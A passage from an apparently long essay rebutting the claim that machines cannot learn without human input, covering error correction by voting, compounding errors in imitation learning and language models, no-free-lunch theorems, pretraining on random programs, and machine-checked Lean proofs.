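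The number of copies of each component grows slowly with the size of the circuit. According to *Probabilistic cellular automata with Andrei Toom* (2023), von Neumann's construction turns a circuit of N components into one whose size is proportional to N log N. A circuit of a million components therefore needs only about twice as many copies of each component as a circuit of a thousand.

The idea also works in neural networks. *Universal Construction and Exact Self-Reproduction in Ternary McCulloch-Pitts Networks* (2026) describes a network that has to output a long string of bytes exactly while random noise disturbs its units. At a noise level of 0.10, the ordinary network failed after 143 bytes. A version with three copies of every unit produced the whole string at both 0.10 and 0.25. Each layer uses the majority value of the three copies in the layer before it, so the computation fails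 only when at least two copies of the same unit are wrong at once.

None of these designs needs an outside signal after the input arrives, so a machine can correct random errors in its own computation without checking anything against the world or asking a person. But voting doesn't protect against a false input, because all the copies receive it.

### When errors really do win

There is also a proof that errors must overwhelm a computation under some conditions. *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (Sun, 2025) explains a theorem by William Evans and Leonard Schulman. The theorem covers every circuit whose components have at most k inputs and each give the wrong output with probability ε, independently of the others.

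The data-processing inequality implies that a component cannot increase the information a signal carries about the original input. Evans and Schulman calculated that a noisy component lets through at most a fraction (1 − 2ε)² of that information. A circuit can compensate by sending the information along several paths, but each extra layer multiplies the number of paths by at most k. If k(1 − 2ε)² is 1 or less, the extra paths cannot make up for the loss.

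For components with three inputs, this happens once ε reaches about 21 per cent. If a circuit of such components computes a function that depends on 1,000 inputs, its answer will be wrong at least 48 per cent of the time for some settings of those inputs, however large the circuit is and however it is arranged. Von Neumann's three-way vote stops helping when ε reaches 1/6, or about 17 per cent. The theorem does not rule out another method that works between 17 and 21 per cent, and Sun leaves open whether one exists.

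This is a true theoretical impossibility, but it applies only above a stated level of noise. Neely and Cole assume that sensors are imperfect but don't say how noisy they are, and even a component that fails once in a million operations is imperfect.

### Copies that make the same mistake

The voting formula depends heavily on the copies failing independently. Three copies that always make the same mistakes are no better than one. Suppose each copy is wrong 1 per cent of the time and a tenth of those errors are common to all the copies. Then adding copies cannot bring the error rate below 0.1 per cent, and a 1,000-step task will succeed at most 37 per cent of the time.

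Von Neumann recognised this danger. In a network with feedback, a component's output can return to it later, so an old error can affect the vote that is supposed to remove it. He warned that it is then possible "that the machine remembers its mistakes" and perpetuates them. The restoring stage shuffles the wires to prevent this. He also called the assumption of a constant failure rate unrealistic, since a component's reliability may depend on its inputs, history and surroundings.

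These warnings support Neely and Cole more strongly than their own theorem does. A learner's beliefs come from the same data and learning method, so they are not independent copies, and one false assumption can distort both a conclusion and the learner's attempt to check it.

### Imitating an expert

Research on imitation learning, in which a machine learns a task by copying an expert, gives a mathematical example of how errors compound. Recordings of a good driver mostly show the middle of the road. If a car trained on them drifts towards the edge, it reaches a situation the recordings don't cover, where it is more likely to make another mistake.

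Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved in 2010 that a learner that makes a mistake with probability ε in the situations the expert encounters may make up to T²ε mistakes over T steps. There are T chances for a first mistake, and each can lead to mistakes in up to T later steps. With an error rate of 0.1 per cent, the bound for a run of 100 steps is ten mistakes, compared with an average of 0.1 if mistakes didn't affect one another.

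*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proposed a remedy called DAgger. The learner drives, the expert shows what the learner should have done in each situation it reached, and the learner trains on all the data collected so far. After several rounds, the data include examples of how to get back from the edge of the road. The bound on the extra loss becomes roughly uTε, where u is the most loss a single mistake can add if the expert takes over immediately afterwards.

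If the expert can recover from a mistake within a few steps, u is small and the total error grows only in proportion to T. If the mistake can't be undone, as when a car has gone over a cliff, u can be as large as T and the remedy doesn't help. So whether errors compound depends partly on how easily mistakes can be undone in the given environment.

The expert can be a program instead of a person. Ross and colleagues used a human driver to teach their program a racing game, but for Super Mario Bros. they used another program that planned its moves almost perfectly.

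*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) found that the T² growth comes partly from how the learner scores its own errors and is not inherent to imitation. The paper uses logarithmic loss, which heavily penalises a learner for giving the expert's action a low probability. With this loss, if the expert always does the same thing in the same situation and the learner uses one set of parameters throughout, the upper bound on the learner's shortfall grows in proportion to T, even without further advice from the expert. In experiments with a simulated walking robot, the shortfall as a share of total reward did not increase with the length of the task.

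If the expert sometimes acts at random, T² growth is still unavoidable in the worst case. But for 14 years, the best general guarantee for learning from recordings alone suggested that errors compound, even though a different training objective could prevent it. A theorem that errors cascade for every possible learner would have to rule out such improvements, including those not yet discovered.

### Language models and their own mistakes

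Sinha and colleagues tested whether language models have a constant error rate. They gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a number. On every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn.

Their accuracy then fell faster than LeCun's formula predicts for a model that is 99 per cent accurate. Even for the best model that had to answer without writing out any reasoning, the chance of an error-free run fell below 50 per cent within 15 turns, compared with 69 steps under the formula. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with answers containing a chosen share of errors. Models with more errors in their history made more new ones on the hundredth turn. The researchers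 call this self-conditioning.

Self-conditioning, in which a model's earlier errors raise its rate of new ones, is the strongest evidence in this literature for something like a cascade. It also occurred in larger models, including several with more than 200 billion parameters. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model trained to continue text will naturally continue error-filled text with more errors.

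But earlier errors did not make later ones more likely in models trained to reason before they answered. Their accuracy on the hundredth turn stayed the same even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. In models without this training, deleting the history reduced the problem. This kind of compounding is therefore a property of certain designs, because it depends on how the model is trained and what it rereads.

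In 2025 the researchers also measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80 per cent accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. No model that had to answer directly managed more than six. These are old figures for a very simple task, but they show an enormous range.

For more realistic work, Sinha and colleagues cite measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR measures the length of a software task by how long it takes a person. In 2025 it found that the length of task leading models could complete with a 50 per cent success rate was doubling about every seven months. By late 2026, models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Under LeCun's formula, halving the error rate, for example from 1 to 0.5 per cent, doubles the length of task a model can complete at the same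 success rate. So a small gain in accuracy per step can let a model complete much longer tasks.

### Do all tokens matter equally?

LeCun's formula treats a wrong comma like a wrong conclusion. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, propose separating the k tokens on which a text really depends from the other n − k:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

In one study, only about 9 per cent of tokens depended strongly on distant context. Suppose a text of 1,000 tokens has 90 such tokens, each with a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, and the others are always right. The chance that the whole text is correct is then about 40 per cent. The original formula, which applies the 1 per cent error rate to every token, gives 0.004 per cent.

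However, if key tokens remain a constant share of the total, the decline is slower but still exponential. With 10,000 tokens, 900 would be key, and the chance of success would fall to about 0.01 per cent. Arbuzov and colleagues get a gentler decline by assuming that the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the total, or stops growing. They acknowledge that their model combines evidence from other work and that nobody has measured all its terms on one test. Their paper gives good reasons to doubt the simple formula but doesn't establish a replacement.

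### A million moves without a mistake

The clearest evidence that errors need not compound comes from the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. A model that got each move right 99.9 per cent of the time would have less than one chance in 10⁴⁵⁵ of finishing without a mistake. In earlier tests, language models went wrong within a few hundred moves.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, completed the whole puzzle with GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that does not reason at length before answering. Each call gave the model only the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the discs, and the model returned one move and the resulting position. The system repeated the call for each step until one answer had three more votes than any other. It discarded answers that were very long or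 in the wrong format, since these were more likely to be wrong.

If the right answer comes up with probability p and there is one wrong alternative, the right one gets k votes ahead first with probability

pᵏ / [pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ].

If p is 99.9 per cent and the required lead is three, the vote goes wrong about once in a billion moves. The chance of completing all the moves is then about 99.9 per cent. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, much like the number of copies in von Neumann's second design.

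The errors were not perfectly independent. One move took 18 rounds of voting, and before the researchers discarded suspicious answers, the first two votes were both wrong far more often than chance would predict. People had also supplied the strategy and divided the task into single moves, so the experiment shows that a system of unreliable steps can carry out a very long plan, but not that it could have found the plan.

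### Hard steps

Voting works less well on a similar puzzle, Checkers Jumping, in which two rows of pieces have to swap places by sliding and jumping. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) again gave models the best strategy and had them make one move at a time. Most moves caused almost no errors, but on a few the models were wrong more than half the time.

Extra votes make an error more likely when the model usually picks the same wrong move. If it chooses the right move 40 per cent of the time and that wrong one 60 per cent, voting until one move leads by three selects the right move in 23 per cent of cases, and voting until one leads by ten does so in less than 2 per cent. Each call received only the current position, so later calls had no information that could reveal the mistake. Pushkin and Abbé call this the "no-recovery bottleneck".

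Their remedy was to have the model continue for eight moves whenever its answers disagreed. It did this both from the current position and from the one before, and the system then took a vote on the move in question. A bad move can lead to a contradiction a few moves later, which gives the model a chance to revise it. OpenAI's o4-mini model had these success rates, in per cent:

| Pieces on each side | Voting on single moves | Looking ahead |
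|---|---|---|
| 11 | 76 | 100 |
| 12 | 16 | 56 |
| 13 | 0 | 76 |

Looking ahead helped with errors that voting could not remove, without any new information from outside. It would not help if all the answers gave the same wrong move, since the system would accept that move immediately. Pushkin and Abbé also found that different models had trouble with mostly different moves, so combining several models might remove more of the shared errors.

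A theorem in *Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Liao, 2026) appears to set a stricter limit. It concerns a model's "decision advantage", the probability the model gives to the right conclusion minus the probability it gives to the opposite. The theorem shows that this advantage shrinks exponentially along a single unbroken line of reasoning. If each step preserves at most 99 per cent of it, an initial advantage of 1 falls to half or less after 69 steps, the same number of steps as in LeCun's model.

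The agreement is expected because Liao assumes, rather than derives, that each step loses a fixed fraction. The theorem also excludes backtracking, resets and outside signals that could remove the accumulated uncertainty. Liao concludes that long reasoning has to consist of shorter segments with some way of stabilising the result in between, not that it is impossible. Meyerson and colleagues' system did this by voting after every move.

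### What the cascade argument would have to prove

To turn their cascade into a theorem, Neely and Cole would have to say how they measure error and prove that c is at least 1 for every learner without human input. Their premises don't establish this bound. Imperfect sensors imply that d is above zero, so new errors will keep occurring, but this doesn't determine how many old ones remain. Perfect memory doesn't establish the bound either, as Solomonoff's predictor shows.

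The most promising route to a theorem is their claim that a learner can always explain away a contradiction. In von Neumann's terms, the learner's checks would share the errors of the beliefs they are meant to test. This can happen, as the hard moves in Checkers Jumping show. A theorem would hold only if it happened in every design and with every kind of outside signal. But some signals, such as the reward from the robot's charger, don't depend on the learner's beliefs.

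The proof would also have to explain why errors don't compound in people. Human senses are imperfect, human memories contain errors, and brains consist of unreliable cells. If these facts alone forced errors to compound, they would rule out human intelligence as well. If errors don't compound in people because evolution gave them a c below 1, the proof would have to show that no machine could get a c below 1 in another way.

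A c below 1 would not be enough to make a learner intelligent. Its error might settle at a level too high for the learner to be useful. c can also differ from one belief to another, so some mistakes may last, like KataGo's mistakes about ring-shaped groups of stones.

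## Whether a learner can start without being given knowledge

Even a learner that repairs its mistakes needs an inductive bias before it has learned anything, because data alone never single out one hypothesis. The bootstrap problem is how a learner with no trusted knowledge could get a good bias. Neely and Cole think a machine could not do this.

### Hume's problem

The Scottish philosopher David Hume described the underlying difficulty in the eighteenth century. Bread has always nourished people, so they expect it to keep doing so. Logic doesn't guarantee this, since bread could stop nourishing people tomorrow without any contradiction. Experience doesn't guarantee it either. Someone who argues that the past will remain a good guide to the future because it has been one so far is assuming what they are trying to prove.

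In 1954 Nelson Goodman argued that even a person who was certain that patterns continue would still not know which ones, as Sterkenburg and Grünwald explain in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2021). Every emerald that anyone has examined was green, but it was also "grue", Goodman's word for things that are green if someone examines them before a certain future date and blue otherwise. Both patterns fit all the emeralds examined so far, but they lead to different predictions about the next one after that date.

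### The no-free-lunch theorem

David Wolpert stated this worry mathematically in the 1990s, and the best-known version dates from 1996. A small example shows the idea. Suppose someone describes papayas by three yes-or-no features: orange, soft and fragrant. They have tasted five of the eight possible types. The three soft ones were tasty and the two firm ones were not. Each of the remaining types, one soft and two firm, could be tasty (T) or not (N), so there are 2³ = 8 ways to label them.

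A sensible learner concludes that soft papayas are tasty and predicts T, N, N. A perverse learner expects the opposite of every pattern it has seen and predicts N, T, T.

| True taste of the soft type and the two firm types | Correct predictions, sensible learner | Correct predictions, perverse learner |
|---|---|---|
| T, T, T | 1 | 2 |
| T, T, N | 2 | 1 |
| T, N, T | 2 | 1 |
| T, N, N | 3 | 0 |
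| N, T, T | 0 | 3 |
| N, T, N | 1 | 2 |
| N, N, T | 1 | 2 |
| N, N, N | 2 | 1 |
| Total out of 24 | 12 | 12 |

If all eight completions are equally likely, both learners get half their predictions right on average. So does any other learner, because each prediction is correct in exactly four of the eight completions.

Wolpert's theorem generalises the table. For any training data d and any two learning algorithms A and B,

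E(error | d, A) = E(error | d, B),

provided that the error is the share of wrong answers on inputs outside the training data and that every possible labelling of those inputs is equally likely. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, gives a striking consequence. One scientist tests several methods on data held back for the purpose and keeps the method that did best. Another runs the same tests and keeps the one that did worst. Under the theorem's assumption, neither choice is better than the other.

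### What "equally valid" assumes

When Neely and Cole call all patterns equally valid, they may mean that the patterns fit the data equally well. This is true but only restates the need for a bias. To conclude that a machine cannot learn, they must also assume that the patterns are equally likely to hold for new cases, which is the uniform assumption in Wolpert's theorem.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald conclude that the uniform assumption amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. If someone filled a bag with balls and tossed a fair coin to decide the colour of each, drawing a hundred white balls would reveal nothing about the next one. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) point out in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* that in such a world, a thousand years of blue skies would leave a green sky tomorrow just as likely as a blue one.

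If nothing about new cases can be inferred from past data, people cannot learn about them either, and a longer education would not help. The assumption would also undermine the evolutionary filter that Neely and Cole rely on. Our ancestors' deaths are past data too, so a fear of heights that saved lives on old cliffs would be no use on a new one. Neely and Cole therefore cannot apply the assumption to machines but exempt humans.

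### Replies to the theorem

One reply is that the real world, unlike the bag of balls, has structure. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) show in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that if every dataset of a given length is equally likely, almost all of them are noise, and the chance that a program can shorten one by even 100 bits is less than one in 10²⁹. Programs can shorten real datasets a great deal. They also took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements, rearranged them as pictures, and gave them to networks designed for recognising images. The networks still learned rules that worked on new cases, so the tables had some structure in common with images.

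Wolpert replies that showing the world is not uniform doesn't show that any particular algorithm works better in it, because the perverse learner wins in as many non-uniform worlds as the sensible one does. He never claimed that the world is uniform, and he says his theorems give no reason to believe it is.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that this repeats the uniform assumption one level up, by treating all possible kinds of world alike. They think it is up to Wolpert to justify that assumption. They still accept a weaker claim from the theorem, that for every algorithm that works from data alone, there is a situation in which it fails and another algorithm succeeds. This claim doesn't need the uniform assumption.

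They add that most algorithms use a model, a restricted set of rules to choose from, as well as data. Suppose the papaya learner may only use rules that depend on a single feature. The five tasted fruits then leave just one rule, that soft papayas are tasty, because the soft ones include orange, green, fragrant and odourless fruits. If taste does depend on a single feature, the learner will be right about all three remaining types. This guarantee is relative to the model, and *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) stresses that no model has an absolute justification, one that would hold whatever the world is like.

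### A free lunch, and who pays for it

The universal prior, which gives more weight to shorter programs, seems to avoid the need to choose a narrow model. Lattimore and Hutter proved that some algorithm does better than guessing when problems come from this prior, though they call the result "extremely weak". In their proof, the learner sees the labels of all but a fixed number of inputs. If every label it sees is 1, it guesses 1 for the rest, and otherwise it does at least as well as chance. The rule "always 1" is so simple that it keeps a fixed share of the prior however many inputs there are, which gives the learner its small advantage.

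They also show that a preference for simple rules can fail if the examples are badly chosen. Suppose each of the sixteen strings of four bits, from 0000 to 1111, is labelled with its own first bit. A learner that sees only the first eight strings sees only the label 0. The simplest rule is then "always 0", which is wrong for all of the other eight. Choosing the strings by coin toss requires no knowledge of the problem, and a learner shown strings chosen this way will very probably find the right rule.

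Wolpert rightly regards arguments of this kind as assuming a prior and then pointing out that some algorithms suit it. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls the uniform assumption "misguided" for any real situation, but the evidence for this is that the world has been orderly so far. Hume argued that past order can't justify expecting future order unless we already assume that the future will resemble the past. A preference for simplicity is therefore an input that no amount of data can replace.

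A learner can benefit from an initial bias that fits the world even if it can't justify that bias, so the bootstrap argument is wrong to require that the learner verify its starting point. Neely and Cole object that a machine could not tell a correct initial pattern from a plausible hallucination, but a newborn animal couldn't either, and it still learns. People also learn from experience without having solved Hume's problem of induction.

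### Must the preference for simplicity come from people?

*Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (Bloem, 2025) uses an old comparison to suggest that a learner can start without being given knowledge. A monkey hitting the keys of a typewriter will eventually produce the works of Shakespeare, but a monkey at a computer will produce them sooner, because it only has to type a program that prints them.

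The difference is enormous even for simpler texts. On a keyboard with two keys, 0 and 1, the chance of randomly typing a thousand zeros in a row is one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰. If some 50-bit program prints a thousand zeros, the chance of typing that program is one in 2⁵⁰. Learning is hopeless in Wolpert's theorem because the outputs themselves are random. If the randomness is instead in the mechanisms that produce the outputs, simple mechanisms are already more likely, without anyone having to build in that preference.

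Something similar happens in neural networks. Goldblum and colleagues found that untrained GPT-style language models with random settings were already more likely to generate simple continuations of a sequence than complicated ones. People had designed the networks, so human input was not strictly absent, but no one had specified which patterns were meaningful.

A random mechanism gives only a very broad bias, which helps only if the data also come from some computable process. This bias contains no information about cliffs or faces. Animals start life with a more specific bias, which evolved.

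### Evolution as an existence proof

Evolution produced general intelligence without human input, starting before brains existed. A modern adult has learned a lot from other people, and a child who grew up alone would fail most definitions of general intelligence. But the first people to count or plant seeds had no one to teach them how. Humanity as a whole got its knowledge from the world and from its own thinking.

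Humans evolved general intelligence without human input, so such input is not logically necessary. An impossibility argument must therefore identify something that evolution had and no machine could have. Neely and Cole propose evolutionary history itself, writing, "No breakthrough can create evolutionary history from nothing."

That is true, but a filter works through a brain's present structure rather than its past, so a faithful simulation of that brain would have the filter too.

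The neuroscientist Anthony Zador estimated in *A critique of pure learning* (2019) how much of this structure a genome could encode. The human genome has about three billion letters, each with four possible values and so two bits, which gives at most six billion bits, or 750 megabytes. The brain has roughly 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ connections. Specifying the target neuron of one connection takes about 37 bits, so a full wiring list would need 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, about 600,000 times what the genome can hold.

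The genome must therefore contain compact rules for growing a brain instead of a list of its connections. Zador thinks these rules still account for most of what animals can do. Spiders, for instance, are born ready to hunt. Because the genome can hold so little information, a limit called the "genomic bottleneck", the rules have to capture what is useful in many situations.

The figure is an upper limit on what the DNA contributes, because much of the genome has nothing to do with the brain. It also leaves out information from the womb and from the living cell needed to read the genome. Nobody knows how to extract the filter from all this, but that is a practical limit. Nothing in the estimate suggests that a human being's starting knowledge is infinite or impossible to copy. If engineers did copy it, the knowledge would still have come from natural selection.

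### Possible, but how hard?

Intelligence could be very hard to produce even though evolution, a blind process, produced it, as Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom argued in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012). Suppose that intelligent life evolves on one suitable planet in ten, or on only one in 10²⁰. In a large enough universe, it evolves somewhere in either case, and everyone who asks the question lives on a planet where it did. We would therefore observe our own existence whether intelligence evolves easily or only through extreme luck.

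The strength of this objection depends on disputed rules for reasoning from one's own existence. Under one of them, the self-indication assumption, one's existence favours theories on which there are many observers, and so favours the view that intelligence evolves easily. Shulman and Bostrom also look for evidence less affected by the objection. Octopuses and crows both solve difficult problems, but their last common ancestor lived more than half a billion years ago and had at most a very simple nervous system, so complex brains have evolved more than once. This doesn't show that the steps before that ancestor were easy, or that the last step to human intelligence was, since that step happened only once.

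The selection effect matters little to the claim that AGI without humans is *theoretically* impossible, because a single success, however lucky, shows that physical processes can produce general intelligence without them. It does matter to anyone who hopes to repeat the process.

### The cost of repeating evolution

Repeating evolution by brute force is far beyond current computers. In a 2020 draft report on forecasting AI, Ajeya Cotra estimated that all animal nervous systems together performed about 10⁴¹ operations over the course of evolution. A data centre with a million chips, each doing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would need about three trillion years to do that many. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) starts from an estimate of roughly 10²⁵ neurons alive at any one time. Simulating each of them for a billion years with a simple model, at 1,000 operations a second, would take about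 3 × 10⁴⁴ operations.

These numbers could be much too high. Most of those neurons belonged to insects and other small animals, and much of natural selection favored traits other than intelligence, such as resistance to disease. Engineers who selected directly for intelligence could skip most of this. The numbers could also be much too low. They leave out the computation needed to simulate the animals' surroundings, and if intelligence evolved on Earth only through great luck, a rerun might have to start over many times. Either way, the limit is a practical one that a more efficient search might remove, so the question is whether a learner can acquire useful biases without human data or a four-billion-year search.

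### Training on random programs

Several groups have tried to give a neural network a general bias before training it on any human data. The idea goes back to universal induction. A network that learns to predict the output of very many random programs should become good at finding patterns in whatever data it is given next.

*Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment at Google DeepMind that trained neural networks on the output of random programs, written in a language of seven instructions. After training, the largest transformers did slightly better than before on algorithmic tasks they had never practised, such as reversing a string. The researchers did not test natural data, and they warned that random programs may not resemble the tasks people care about.

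Bloem took that further step a year later. His method starts with a store of random and constant sequences. A network with random settings transforms some of them, and the results go back into the store. A new random network then repeats the process, so that many sequences are transformed several times by meaningless computation. A transformer then learns to predict the sequences.

Without any further training, the transformer clearly beat chance on Wikipedia, a German book and computer code. It also beat a Markov model, a simple predictor that counts which characters tend to follow which in the same passage. On most of the artificial test sets, it lost to the Markov model. It could not learn that six random bits would be followed by the same bits in reverse. When Bloem then trained the transformer on real text or code, it reached its final level about a million examples sooner than a network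 that started from scratch.

Larger models benefit too. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) first trained language models on grids of 144 cells that change step by step under a random rule, much as in the Game of Life. To predict a grid's next state, a model has to work out the rule from the earlier states. A warm-up on 164 million tokens of this data improved the perplexity of models with up to three billion parameters by roughly 4 to 6 per cent on most of the text they trained on afterwards, and they learned up to 1.6 times faster. The grids also worked better than a warm-up on 1.6 billion tokens of actual text.

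The gain in reasoning was small. On a test of school mathematics, the share of problems that a model solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 36.6 to 37.9 per cent. The models also still needed billions of tokens of human text after the warm-up. The experiment therefore shows that random rules can supply part of a useful bias, but not that they can replace human text.

### A learner that chooses its own patterns

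Most random programs are dull, so *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for interesting ones. Two networks, a generator and a learner, start with random settings. The generator writes short programs, a computer runs them, and the learner trains to predict their output.

The difficulty is how to reward the generator. This is close to telling meaningful patterns from meaningless ones with no human to ask, a problem that Neely and Cole call unsolvable. Cowsik and colleagues first considered rewarding programs whose output was hard to predict, but a program can make its output arbitrarily hard to predict by adding random bytes. They instead chose to reward the generator more when a program's output would push the learner's settings in the direction those settings have been moving over roughly the second half of training so far. Noise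 pushes the settings in a different direction each time, so its effects cancel out, while patterns that recur in many programs keep pushing them the same way.

The learner never trained on text, images, speech or music, but its predictions of all four improved steadily as Cowsik and colleagues used more computing power. It improved much more slowly when it trained on a fixed distribution of random programs. The generator produced the Fibonacci sequence (1, 1, 2, 3, 5 …) by round 512, but none of 164 million randomly sampled programs did. The learner could also pick up new tasks, such as adding numbers, from a few examples.

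This is good evidence against the idea that a machine without human filters must be overwhelmed by meaningless patterns. But the learner was not free of human influence. The researchers chose the reward after trying several others, and they tuned settings such as the learning rate by checking how well the learner predicted real text and DNA. The networks were also tiny, with fewer than 25 million parameters. Data from hand-written grammars, which people had designed to resemble language, still gave better results on text and code.

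Self-play can supply structure that many sources share, such as repetition or nesting, but not facts about a particular world, so a learner that starts this way must eventually observe something. Cowsik and colleagues acknowledge this further limit, which larger networks would not remove.

### Good on average, bad in rare worlds

Even the shared structure comes without a firm guarantee. In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) studied networks that only approximate the ideal predictor, as any real network must. The extra error is small when averaged over all environments in proportion to their prior weight, but it can be huge in a particular environment.

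Suppose a sequence begins in a way that has a one-in-a-million probability under the prior. A network could predict well everywhere else and guess at random after that beginning. Each random guess adds at most one bit of loss, and the beginning is so rare that 10,000 guesses add only a hundredth of a bit to the average loss. The network would look almost perfect on average but make 10,000 useless predictions in the rare environment. For the universal prior, the possible damage grows exponentially with the complexity of the environment.

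The world a robot starts in is certainly complex, so this is a serious problem for a learner trained only on random programs. Li and Teng show that training more on the kinds of environment that matter reduces the problem. People could choose those environments. The robot's own camera could also supply examples, since it records the world the robot has to deal with.

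## Whether a learner can check itself without humans

A learner that starts with a good bias will still reach some false conclusions, and it needs a way to find them. Several kinds of check need no human judge, although Neely and Cole think that only human judgement can reliably find a machine's errors. These checks differ in how many errors they catch and which questions they apply to.

### Five checks

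The most basic way for a learner to check itself is to test its predictions. A robot can predict its camera's next image and compare the prediction with the image that arrives. A large mismatch means something in its model is wrong. The robot can easily repeat this check because new images keep coming, but it only tests beliefs about things that affect what the camera records.

In an experiment, the learner also chooses what to observe, so it can distinguish between explanations that fit everything it has seen so far. Suppose a machine has recorded a barometer's needle dropping before every storm. To test whether the needle causes the storms, it can push the needle down on a clear day and check whether a storm follows. If a robot sees a cat disappear at one end of a sofa and reappear at the other, it can drive to where it can see behind the sofa and check whether the cat walks through there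 the next time.

A learner can test a program by running it and comparing its output with the result it should produce. A test might give a sorting program the list 3, 1, 2 and check that it returns 1, 2, 3. But tests catch only the errors they trigger, so a program that returns every list unchanged will pass any test whose list is already in order.

A proof checker accepts a mathematical proof only if each step follows a fixed rule of logic. Unlike a set of tests, an accepted proof covers every case to which the theorem applies.

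Consistency tests compare a learner's beliefs with one another. If a machine estimates that the straight-line distances are 5 kilometres from A to B, 7 from B to C, and 15 from A to C, at least one estimate is wrong, because the direct route from A to C can't be longer than the route through B. The test doesn't show which estimate is wrong, and passing it doesn't show that the beliefs are true, because false beliefs can also be consistent. A computer can do these tests, as it can run code and check proofs, without new observations of the world.

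### How a computer checks a proof

Mathematics provides the strongest example of checking without a human judge. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. This usually takes so many steps that a computer does it. In Lean, a programming language for such proofs, a program called the kernel checks each step. It rejects an invalid step whoever or whatever wrote it, so an AI can make thousands of failed attempts with no harm beyond the lost time.

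Google DeepMind trained AlphaProof in this way. The program attempted proofs, Lean accepted or rejected them, and training made the program more likely to produce the steps of accepted proofs. Together with a companion program for geometry, it reached silver-medal standard on the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad problems, which are set for school students. Nature published DeepMind's paper on this performance in November 2025, according to Lean FRO, which develops Lean. But people had translated the contest problems into Lean by hand, and AlphaProof had started from human proofs.

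On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude, the company's AI. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns where a certain function equals zero, which helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. The proof has 17 million lines, probably more than all the Lean code people have ever written, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

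Reading the proof nonstop at one line a second would take more than six months, but computers checked it in about a day. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), several independent checkers accepted the proof. Two other tools confirmed that it proves exactly the version of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports a separate check in which all 175,187 files compiled and the results depended only on Lean's three standard axioms.

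People still contributed a great deal. Riemann posed the question, and human experts vetted its formal statement. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described that statement before anyone had a proof. The proof builds on definitions and smaller results that mathematicians have been adding to Mathlib for years. *From Trust to Verification* (Simons Foundation, 2026) describes a workshop where participants worked eight hours a day for five days on a single theorem about primes. Alpöge worked with Claude on the proof, and Claude had learned from human writing.

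So the proof is not an example of intelligence without human input, but no person had to check its millions of steps or even understand them. Rubinstein's draft explanation for human readers is 265 pages long and still depends on thirteen statements that it doesn't prove.

### What a checked proof leaves open

A proof checker can establish that a proof proves its formal statement, but not that the statement means what people think it means. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematics blog Xena, gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. An obvious way of writing this in the proof checker Lean is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The post also looks at 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026. For about 38 of them,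 the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did.

Translating ordinary language into a formal language is a separate problem. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem. It also reports that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, doesn't correspond to the written proof. This matters to anyone who wants to use Lean to check the written proof, but the Lean proof doesn't depend on the written one. A machine that stated its conjectures in a formal language from the start would not need to translate them.

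A machine can also get some evidence that its definitions are right. The company Axiom produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of a large class of symmetries. The statement alone relies on about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions, and the Xena post's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the most intricate definitions. According to the post, the proof working is by far the best evidence that the definitions are right. A wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false, so Lean should have rejected any proof of it.

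The checkers can contain errors. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open question about sequences of whole numbers. Both Lean's kernel and an older version of an independently written kernel accepted it. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the false proof exploited two unrelated bugs, one in each kernel. Lean's developers had a fix for their kernel an hour after receiving the bug report.

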